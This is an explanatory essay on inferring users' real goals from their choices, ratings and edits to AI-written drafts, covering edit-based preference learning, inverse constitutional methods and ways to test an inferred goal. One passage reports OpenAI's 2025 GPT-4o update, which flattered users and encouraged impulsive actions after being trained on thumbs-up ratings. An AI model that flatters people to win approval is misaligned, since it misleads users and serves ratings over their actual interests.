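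Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had some success with a short list of possible mistakes. They had language models play three games in which a model's own payoff could conflict with the group's or with the environment, and estimated each model's preferences along with habits such as short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and choosing at random. This predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning, and estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. The players were language models with assigned personalities, so the study is only indirect evidence about people. But because the researchers had set the models' priorities themselves, they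 could check the estimates against them, and the two broadly matched, with some exceptions.

A person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer, but the observer has to know about the bias to interpret their choices correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person would walk away from the hole whichever reward they preferred, so their behaviour wouldn't reveal their preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the reward they liked better.

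People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or biased people assumed their way of choosing stays fixed. A new user of an email assistant may accept X because they don't know the assistant can shorten an email without removing the deadline, so their later choices may be better evidence of what they want.

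### When approval and goals come apart

A user can also knowingly choose or praise something that doesn't serve their goals. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest eating nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

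They model a person scrolling through posts or videos as two decision makers. One is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability $p$. The other thinks ahead and gets to decide only when the impulsive one isn't interested. The person gets an average value $v$ from each item until they have had enough. After every item, there is a probability $q$ that they still want more. Each item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. If the person keeps watching until they have had enough, the model gives an average net benefit per visit of

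$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{W\,p}{1-p}$$

The first term covers the items the person wanted, on average $1/(1-q)$ of them. The second covers the $p/(1-p)$ items they watched on impulse after having had enough. The table uses $v=2$ and $W=1$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Items wanted | Items watched on impulse | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
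| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the last two rows. Visits in both are longer than in the first row, but the user is much better off in one and much worse off in the other. In this model, usage can keep rising until people suddenly quit. For example, if the platform went on to raise $p$ to 0.9, an average visit would do more harm than good, and a user who realised this would stop visiting altogether.

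The paper treats the forward-thinking preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and behaviour alone couldn't justify it. The assumption seems right for most uses of an assistant. An angry tenant might enjoy a draft that calls the landlord a crook and rate it highly, but would probably still prefer one that gets the boiler fixed.

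OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI believes this change, combined with others, weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

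OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The failure of the user test is easier to explain, because the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well on all three. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

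Expectations can affect ratings even when nobody flatters the user. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, each person saw a page supposedly about their model. A third saw an accurate description, a third saw a description of a stronger model from the same family, and a third saw one of a weaker model. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

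Before using their models, the overselling group rated their model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while the underselling group rated theirs 4.79. For usefulness and ease of use, the groups gave ratings of 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. The gaps narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the work, but the work was better when the model was actually stronger.

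The researchers also tested which factors predicted how much a person's ratings of the model changed. The table shows how many standard deviations the change in rating rose with each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in the person's confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
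| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically distinguishable from zero. Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings from users, including those behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model. I don't think the study shows that much. It predicted changes in ratings, and someone who expected good work and got it has no reason to change their rating. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with people's at only 0.30, about as closely as people's scores correlated with each other. Such noisy scores would make quality look less important than it is. Chatbot Arena's voters also compare anonymous models, so a model's reputation can affect their votes only if they recognise its style. Because it used random assignment, the study is still good evidence that a description can change how people rate the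 same model, which is a reason to hide the model's name or record what users expected.

### Data that narrow the possibilities

Extra choices are most useful when the possible goals predict different answers. More choices between X and Y will never show whether a user cares about the deadline or the bullets, so the assistant could offer a plain paragraph that keeps the deadline and a bulleted draft that omits it. If the two explanations are equally likely and each goal makes its preferred draft worth 2 and the other 0, a single choice of the plain paragraph raises the probability that the deadline matters from 0.50 to 0.88.

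Choices in varied situations help for the same reason. A user who keeps the deadline in an email to a landlord, drops the date from a thank-you note and keeps the price in a message to a plumber probably wants to keep details the recipient has to act on. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity if each can reveal something the other can't. They also find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when they come from one environment, so changing the situation may help more than changing the type of feedback. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations of the desired behaviour were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful for fine-tuning later. For an email assistant, that would mean starting with emails the user has written, then using choices between drafts to settle the details.

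Tasks with a known goal help separate goals from mistakes. An evaluator could ask people which draft is more likely to get a landlord to act, and compare their answers with what landlords respond to. If people choose correctly 88% of the time, a $\beta$ of 1 is about right for the utilities in the landlord example. If they usually choose X, their choice of X for their own email is poor evidence that they only want brevity. This calibration is most reliable when the test resembles the real task, since people's biases may vary by area.

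Known constraints and circumstances can rule out some goals and make others more likely. If the landlord has already ignored two emails, the prior probability that the user wants action might be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and one choice of Y would then raise it to 0.93. If a notice has no legal effect without a date, the assistant should keep the date whatever the user's choices suggest about length.

Delayed ratings let users judge the result as well as the draft. Two weeks after the user sends the email, the assistant could ask whether the email did what they needed. By then, the angry tenant knows whether the insults worked, and the user who overlooked the missing deadline may have noticed the omission. But fewer people will answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The landlord may also have fixed the boiler for reasons unrelated to the email. An evaluator can reduce these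 problems by choosing at random which users to ask and following up with those who don't reply. The evaluator can also randomly assign users different kinds of draft and compare the average delayed ratings. If one kind gets more thumbs-up on the day but lower ratings two weeks later, the thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide to what those users wanted.

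## Inferring a goal from edits

A user's edits to a draft show which parts fell short and how the user wanted them changed, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong. Many people edit what an assistant writes before they send it, so developers get this evidence without paying for it. Someone about to send an email also has more reason to read it carefully than a paid rater does.

Suppose the assistant shortens the email to the landlord to these 33 words:

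> Hi Mr Ellis, I hope you are well. The boiler has stopped working and we have no hot water. Could you send someone to repair it? Thanks so much for all your help.

The user's original email asked for the repair by Friday. Before sending the draft, the user deletes the pleasantries and puts the deadline back, which leaves 23 words:

> Hi Mr Ellis, the boiler has stopped working and we have no hot water. Could you send someone to repair it by Friday?

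### Four kinds of evidence in one edit

Developers can train an assistant to imitate the user's edited version as an example of a good response to the request. The quality of that example depends on when the user stopped editing, and a user in a hurry may stop once the text is good enough.

The edit also shows that the user preferred the new version to the old one. In an ordinary comparison, a rater can pick either draft with one click. This user could have kept the first draft with no effort but chose to edit it, so the improvement was presumably worth more than the work. The user could also have saved effort by making only one of the two changes. The user therefore preferred the final version to three others: the original, one with only the deadline restored and one with only the pleasantries removed. These comparisons give evidence about each change separately, whereas a single choice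 between drafts X and Y couldn't show whether a user cared about the deadline or the bullets.

A third kind of evidence is the *edit cost*, a measure of how much the user changed. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Software usually counts in tokens, the word pieces that language models process, but words work too. Counted in words, removing "I hope you are well" takes five deletions. Turning the seven-word thank-you into "by Friday" takes at least seven edits, two substitutions and five deletions. The total is 12, or 0.36 per word of the draft.

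Edit cost measures how much effort an edit takes, not how much it matters. Restoring the two-word deadline alone would have had an edit cost of 2, and deleting the pleasantries alone would have had an edit cost of 12. An assistant that learned only to reduce edit cost would work on the pleasantries first, although the deadline matters more to someone with no hot water.

Finally, the edit suggests a rule in words, such as "leave out pleasantries and keep deadlines". A rule can carry over to emails about other subjects, but one edit fits many rules. The user may dislike pleasantries everywhere or only with this landlord, and may want to keep every date or only deadlines. Edits to other emails can help tell these rules apart, using Bayes' rule in the same way as for choices between drafts.

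### Classifying the reasons for edits

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys research on why people revise texts. It distinguishes an edit action, such as inserting a phrase or splitting a sentence, from an *edit intention*, the writer's purpose. Most classifications first separate surface edits, which keep the meaning, from edits that change it. In a common simplified version, surface edits improve fluency or formatting. Edits that change the meaning elaborate (add information), verify (correct a fact or add a citation) or simplify (remove redundancy or complexity). Restoring the deadline is an elaboration, and deleting the pleasantries is a simplification.

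The intention behind an edit affects how far it generalises. Almost anyone would correct a misspelling of the landlord's name, so that edit reveals an error in the draft but little about this user. Deleting pleasantries from five emails in a row suggests a personal preference.

Edit distance can't supply these labels. In the example, the calculation treats "by Friday" as a replacement for two words of thanks, although the user made two unrelated changes. Lan and colleagues explain that string matching often merges distinct actions like this and fails to recognise moved text. Newer methods match passages by meaning instead. Even with good matching, labels from different projects are hard to compare, because researchers have built separate classifications for Wikipedia, student essays, news and other kinds of text. Some categories, such as "Style and Readability", have neither a definition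 nor an example.

Asking the writer may be easier. Some datasets in the survey pair revisions with the editors' own comments, and an email assistant could offer an optional box for explaining a change. Even a short reason like "he ignores emails without a date" would eliminate several of the possible rules.

### From edits to preferences in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an early system that learns such rules. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives a user's edits, that a few words can describe it, and that it may differ from one kind of document to another. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

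1. When a request arrives, convert its text into a vector and find the most similar earlier requests, for example the closest five.
2. Retrieve the preferences stored with those requests and ask a language model to merge them into one short description. For a new user, the description is empty.
3. Write a response using that description.
4. Let the user edit the response, and calculate the edit cost.
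5. If the cost is above a small threshold, ask the language model what preference best explains the edit. If it is at or below the threshold, keep the description from step 2.
6. Store the preference together with the request's vector.

CIPHER uses the threshold because a language model asked to explain a nearly empty edit will conclude that the user has no preference, when the draft may already have matched what the user wanted. CIPHER never retrains the model, so running it for many users takes little compute. Users can also read and correct the stored preferences.

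After the landlord edit, CIPHER might store "direct, no pleasantries" with the email about the boiler. It would probably retrieve this for an email to a letting agent, but not for a letter to the user's grandmother.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 requests each. GPT-4 served as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different preference for each of five document sources and four note sources. For example, its preference for Wikipedia pages was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The assistant was not told the preference or the source. The table shows the total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs.

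| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for every source | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Applying one preference to every source produced worse summaries than learning no preferences, so the context that CIPHER stores with each preference matters. For example, a user may want one source summarized as a children's story and another as notes.

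Large gaps to the true preference remained. The most common failure the researchers found on the summaries was in step 5, where GPT-4 often missed that the user wanted short texts or short sentences. Less editing didn't guarantee a correct inference. On emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing inferred a description closest to the right one of the four preferences only 36% of the time, when chance was 25%. Another version did so 49% of the time but needed 50% more editing, although the amount of editing varied a lot between runs.

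GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Current models may explain edits much better.

### Training a model on edits

A company with thousands of logged edits can also retrain its assistant. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, January 2026) compares three ways to do this. The first trains the model to imitate the edited texts. The second trains it to favour each edited text over the draft it replaced. The third learns to predict the edit cost of a response and then trains the model to write responses with a low predicted cost.

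Their theory rests on an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(Y\mid X)$ be the probability that a user who receives text $X$ changes it to $Y$. Let $\pi^*$ give the probabilities with which an ideal assistant would write each text. The *balance equation* is

$$\frac{q(Y\mid X)}{q(X\mid Y)}=\frac{\pi^*(Y)}{\pi^*(X)}$$

Suppose the ideal assistant is four times as likely to write the email with the deadline as the one without it. Then a user must be four times as likely to add the deadline when it is missing as to delete it when it is there.

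"Ideal" here means an assistant that keeps edit costs low without moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi^*(Y)\propto \pi_0(Y)\,e^{-c(Y)/\tau}$$

where $c(Y)$ is the expected edit cost of $Y$, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the assistant closer to the original.

These two equations justify treating edits as comparisons. The pair $X$ and $Y$ can enter the log in two ways: the assistant writes $X$ and the user changes it to $Y$, or the reverse. The probability that $Y$ is the edited version is therefore

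$$\frac{\pi_0(X)\,q(Y\mid X)}{\pi_0(X)\,q(Y\mid X)+\pi_0(Y)\,q(X\mid Y)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(X)-c(Y))/\tau}}$$

Substituting the balance equation cancels the $\pi_0$ terms and gives the right-hand side. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a lower edit cost in place of a higher strength.

The balance equation, taken literally, rules out users who only improve a draft. It requires that if some users change $X$ to $Y$, and the original model could write either, some users also change $Y$ to $X$. But users who want a deadline hardly ever delete one, so the equation is at best a convenient approximation.

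Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of reaching the best response in a single edit. They prove that editing then leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the original distance between the drafts and the ideal assistant's texts. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, up to 70% of the distance can remain. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly can be just as far from the ideal, and more data of the same kind won't fix this.

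Learning from preferences avoids this limit, because a half-finished edit is still better than the draft. But it needs more data if the logged pairs give little information about the responses a trained model might give. Learning from costs works best when a simple pattern explains the costs and the original model already writes good responses fairly often. So no method is best for every set of users and drafts.

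The researchers propose training several models and letting a *bandit algorithm* choose among them once users start sending requests. Such an algorithm balances using the option that has done best so far against trying the others. For request number $t$, theirs picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{average edit cost so far}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is how often it has used that model, and $\alpha$ controls how much it explores. Suppose $t$ is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A model with an average cost of 0.30 over 12 uses gets a value of 0.05. One with an average of 0.35 over four uses gets −0.08, so the algorithm tries it again, because four uses are too few to show that it is worse.

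The researchers reused the tasks of Gao and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Qwen 3 32B as the user. A "strong" simulated user edited each response to meet every preference on its list, while a "weak" one edited for only a random subset. Each training set had 20,000 edits for summaries or 10,000 for emails. The final test always used the strong user. The table shows the average edit cost relative to the length of the response.

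| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preferences together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choice among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

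As the theory predicts, imitation suffered when the training edits were incomplete, most clearly on summaries. Learning from preferences suffered less, but on summaries with the strong user's edits it did worse than no training. The bandit never came first but was never far behind. In the worst case, it fell short of the best method by 0.159 on average, compared with 0.161 for the model that combined both kinds of training, a difference far too small to matter. The researchers didn't test learning from costs because the version they analysed was too hard to implement.

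### Predicting what the user will ask to change

If the request and the draft contained everything about the user's goal, a good enough assistant could predict the edit before the user made it. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, November 2026) tested how often language models can predict such edits, using 1,136 real ChatGPT conversations from the first seven months of 2025. In each conversation, the user asked for a change to something ChatGPT had written, such as code, a document or an email. Models read the conversation up to that request and made five guesses at what it would be. A guess counted only if it covered every change the user asked for. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the matches and agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 cases.

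The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, included the right request among its five guesses in 47% of conversations. Guessing the same five popular requests every time matched 17%. The model matched 66% of requests that asked for one change and 13% of those that asked for three or more.

The match rate differed most by whether the user brought in new information. GPT-6.1 Sol matched 57% of requests that added nothing new, such as those for a shorter text or a corrected error. It matched 18% of requests that contained a fact, name, constraint or goal missing from the conversation. (Judging by these figures, about a quarter of the requests added new information.) In one case, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session. The user then asked it to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host the session, which had not come up in the conversation.

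Part of a user's goal is therefore not in the context, and better reasoning can't recover it reliably. A model can still guess additions that many people make. At least one of the models and fixed lists in the study matched 30% of the requests that added new information, and newer models may do better. But no assistant could infer from the landlord email that the tenant will be away on Thursday. It would have to ask, or leave the tenant an easy way to add that.

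Kikuta also trained a small model to predict when the guesses were likely to be right, so that a chatbot could show suggestions only then. At one setting, this raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 47% to 62%, but the chatbot would show suggestions 72% less often and keep only 37% of the correct ones. Every conversation in the benchmark contains a request for a change, so the study doesn't measure how well models can tell that a user is already satisfied.

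### Why no edit is not approval

A user may leave a draft alone because it is perfect, because it is tolerable, or because they didn't read it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) criticises PRELUDE because a draft good enough to be left unedited has no edit cost, so the assistant can't tell whether the draft met all of the user's preferences or only about two-thirds of them.

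CIPHER can make an error harder to remove. Suppose it has wrongly inferred that the user likes formal greetings, and the user sends a draft with one unchanged because they are in a hurry. CIPHER then stores the wrong preference again. Its next search for similar emails may find two records that support the mistake, although the user never approved of it.

A drop in editing is ambiguous for the same reason. It could come from better drafts, less checking or both. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people organise seminars by email and turns their edits into reusable rules and templates. Ten people used it in a simulation on two consecutive days. Their average rating of the effort involved fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). One participant reported making fewer edits because the drafts had become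 closer to their own style. Another planned to spend less time checking individual replies the next day because they had come to trust the system.

An evaluator can separate these explanations by logging what happened to each draft as well as how much the user edited it. Otherwise, a user who closes the window and writes the email alone may be recorded as making no edits, though the draft was useless to them. It also helps to pick a random tenth of the unedited drafts and ask the users who received them, "Would you have changed anything if you had had more time?"

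### How drafts influence edits

People who edit a draft often keep its structure. In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, an assistant wrongly infers that the user likes questions and answers, and summarises an encyclopedia article about hot dogs in that format. The user, simulated by a language model, wants a text for young children and rewrites the sentences in simple, cheerful language, but keeps the four questions. When the simulated user writes the summary from scratch, it produces two ordinary paragraphs.

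An assistant that learned from the edited summary would find support for its own mistake. The same could happen with the landlord email. If the assistant always wrote bullets, many users would correct the wording and leave the bullets, and the log would fill with bulleted emails that users had apparently approved. Randomly varying the format of the drafts would help show whether users prefer bullets. If users who receive paragraphs keep paragraphs and users who receive bullets keep bullets, most of them probably don't care much about the format.

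Edit distance is also a problem because two texts can satisfy the same preference in different words. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked a model for two haiku about hot dogs and one plain sentence. The edit distance from the first haiku was 17 to the second haiku and 16 to the sentence. By this measure, someone who wanted the first haiku would be slightly better off with the sentence than with the second haiku.

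To avoid the influence of drafts, the researchers built a benchmark in which the user and the assistant write separate texts for the same task. PROSE, their method for inferring preferences from the user's texts, beat CIPHER by 33 points on a scale where 0 is the score with no information about the user and 100 is the score with the user's true preferences. The gap doesn't measure how much damage drafts do, because the researchers had adapted CIPHER to learn from the same separately written texts.

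Asking people to write everything themselves would also defeat the purpose of an assistant. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that writing summaries from scratch would probably make the system less pleasant to use. Emails the user wrote before getting the assistant are a good substitute, since none of the assistant's drafts influenced them.

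### One-off facts and lasting preferences

From the landlord edit, an assistant could wrongly learn to ask for everything by Friday, or wrongly treat the deadline as irrelevant to the user's preferences. CIPHER's instructions make the second error more likely because they limit the language model's answer to a short phrase about the user's general preferences in "writing style and formatting", and only to preferences that are widely used. From this edit, CIPHER would probably learn to drop the pleasantries but learn nothing about the deadline, which was the part that mattered for getting the boiler fixed.

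The original email helps the assistant decide how general a rule to infer from the edit. The email contained the deadline, so the assistant had removed something the user wanted to keep, and "keep deadlines when shortening" is a sensible rule to try. If the user had added a deadline that wasn't in the original, the edit would be weaker evidence of a rule, because the user may only just have thought of the deadline.

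Rules can also become too broad when a system generalises from a single decision. In an example from Long and colleagues, a speaker asks to give a talk by video and the organiser types "Zoom is allowed." The system then records a policy of allowing Zoom for any speaker who asks. The organiser may have meant that, or may have made an exception only for that speaker. The system displays its policies and lets users edit them, so the organiser has a chance to notice and correct a rule that is too broad.

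Some edits are poor training material even if the user had good reasons for them. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies clinicians' edits to AI-written medical documentation, warns against assuming that all of them are suitable training targets. Suppose a doctor adds a symptom that the patient mentioned outside the recorded consultation. The edited note is more accurate, but a model trained to produce it from the recording would learn to invent symptoms.

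PROSE reduces this problem by checking each inferred preference against other texts by the same user. In one case, this removed "include personal details about characters", a preference inferred from a single story. But the check improved the assistant's writing by less than two points on the 100-point scale, partly because models tended to ignore preferences that didn't fit the new task. It should matter more for an instruction like "ask for repairs by Friday", which a model could easily follow in the wrong email.

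### Simulated and real editors

Most of this evidence comes from language models playing users, and these simulated users are probably easier to learn from than people in several ways. Those of Gao and colleagues had a fixed list of preferences, never got tired and never added a fact that only they knew. Their preferences also overlapped with one another and with what language models do anyway. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that "short", "brief" or "concise" appeared repeatedly, and that a preference for "clear" writing hardly changes a model's output.

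Simulated users can also make unnecessary edits. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to revise responses, it edited every one, even those that already met the preference. They had to add a separate question about whether the response was satisfactory, and allow an edit only if GPT-4 answered no.

Their tests with people were small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those of the best alternative in 73% of cases. Three other people edited summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. In both tests, the researchers told people which style to prefer. The results show that people could apply the preferences they were given, but not that CIPHER could discover people's own preferences.

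Misra and colleagues' weak user is more realistic because it leaves some problems unfixed, but it chooses them at random. A person is more likely to skip changes that take a lot of work or seem unimportant. A tenant may take two seconds to add a missing date but put up with a clumsy paragraph. Real edits would therefore understate how much users dislike the problems that are hardest to fix, and collecting more edits wouldn't correct this.

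Before relying on a simulated user, an evaluator can give the same 100 drafts to it and to real users who have their own emails to send. The evaluator can then compare how many drafts each group leaves untouched, how many problems they fix per draft, and how often they add information that was in neither the request nor the draft. In Kikuta's conversations, about a quarter of the requests for changes added such information. If the simulated user never adds any, an assistant's results with it will be too optimistic.

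## Writing the inferred goal down and testing it

An inferred goal is easier to check when it is written as a sentence than when it is stored as a table of probabilities or a set of model weights. If an assistant stores the sentence "This tenant wants to keep every date the recipient has to act on," the tenant can correct it, and an evaluator can predict which drafts the tenant would choose if it were true. CIPHER infers such sentences from single edits, while other methods infer them from hundreds or thousands of choices at once.

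### Proposing principles and keeping those that predict

In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a "constitution"), and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from people's choices between pairs of responses and looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices:

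1. Show a language model one pair and the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Do this for every pair.
2. Group the principles that have similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
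5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top few.

For example, across 100 pairs of shortened emails, "select the draft that keeps the deadline" might be relevant to 40 pairs and right on 32 of them, for a net score of 24. "Select the shorter draft" might be relevant to 95 pairs and right on 57, for a net score of 19, so the deadline principle would rank higher. But if only eight of the pairs had involved a deadline, step 5 would have discarded that principle even if it was right on all eight. An evaluator should therefore check the discarded principles for any that rarely apply but matter a great deal when they do.

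It is hard to tell whether such a list works, because language models can already predict what most people like. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of responses, each judged by four people, GPT-4o matched the majority's choices about as often with the principles as without them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the choices, labeling the rejected response as preferred, and derived principles from 65 pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the principles and 27% without them. The principles therefore contained information that the model hadn't supplied. A complete reversal is an unusually simple pattern, though, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find subtle tastes.

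The method can also reveal habits that raters might not mention. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 choices. When one response was formatted more like a numbered list than the other, raters chose it 73% of the time in AlpacaEval, 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,396 people from varied backgrounds.

### Finding the differences before the preferences

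A language model that has to explain a choice will suggest reasons that sound plausible, and may miss the others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, first find out how the responses differ, without looking at the choices:

1. Convert both responses in each pair to vectors and subtract one from the other. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed set. Here it used about four out of 32 for each pair.
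2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the feature in words. Have another model use that description to mark which response has more of the feature in 300 new pairs. Discard the description if the marks don't correlate with the feature.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from each feature, allowing for the difference in length.

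The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, so an evaluator can find a gap, such as a set of drafts that all keep the deadline, before paying raters.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how much some features changed a response's chance of winning, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is a 2022 collection of ratings of chatbot replies.

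| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

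The readable features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.766, so the features kept about two-thirds of its advantage over chance. Some raters in Community Alignment had also written explanations of their choices, which the method never used. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the features active in the pair the rater compared, versus 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

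The same approach can show where people differ. Most people in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and they differed more on this than on any other feature. An assistant that wrote the landlord email in bullets for everyone would therefore give a sizeable minority of users the wrong format.

### Why a list of principles is not yet a rule

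"Keep deadlines" and "prefer the shorter draft" could both be true of the tenant, but they favour different drafts of the landlord email, so a list containing both doesn't determine which to send. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir, Findeis and colleagues measured how much this matters, using three datasets and six language models.

They applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, and the vote matched them 60.7% of the time. The language model was presumably filling gaps in the list with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy didn't come from the written principles.

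Different models also applied the same principle differently. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. The same model asked twice gave the same answer only 81% of the time, which means that much of the disagreement between models would have appeared even without changing the model.

Clifford and colleagues then dropped weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples where they had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and majority voting nearly matched the language model, at 64.6% to 65.5%. The rewriting did little to improve agreement between different models, so an evaluator should test a written goal with the model that will apply it, and test it again when the model changes. It also helps to state the order of priority in the goal, as in "Make it as short as possible without removing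 any date the recipient has to act on."

### Five tests of a written goal

The easiest test is to predict choices that weren't used to write the statement. This guards against statements that fit by luck, a serious risk when there is little data. If 100 useless principles each matched a user's choices no better than independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one would match eight or more of nine choices is about 86%. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from nine and twelve choices, with none left over for testing. The principles fitted each user's choices better than the other user's, but that doesn't show they would predict new choices.

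The evaluator should hold out whole emails, because two pairs of drafts of the same email are nearly the same question. The language model also has to predict choices better with the statement than without it. If it predicts 30 of 40 held-out choices correctly with the statement, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 60% to 86%, so a model that gets 70% without the statement may be just as good. Even a clear success doesn't show which feature mattered when two always occur together, like the deadline and the bullets in draft Y.

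The next test is to predict choices in a new situation. A principle such as "avoid mentioning sustainability" would do well on held-out pairs from Community Alignment, but the raters probably weren't hostile to the subject, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Someone who asks how to cut their heating bill might welcome advice about it. New situations expose rules like this that are too broad, but a failed prediction may mean either that the statement was wrong from the start or that the person wants something different in the new setting. Jokes, for example, helped responses on Reddit and hurt them in HH-RLHF.

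Neither of these tests shows that the feature caused the choice. Findeis and colleagues and Movva and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods find only correlations. To test for a cause, the evaluator can build pairs that differ only in the inferred feature:

1. Take a draft with a deadline and make a copy without it.
2. Add neutral words to the copy so that both are the same length, and keep the format the same.
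3. Do this for about 20 emails, half in paragraphs and half in bullets.
4. Randomise which draft comes first, and mix the pairs with ordinary ones so that the user doesn't guess the purpose.

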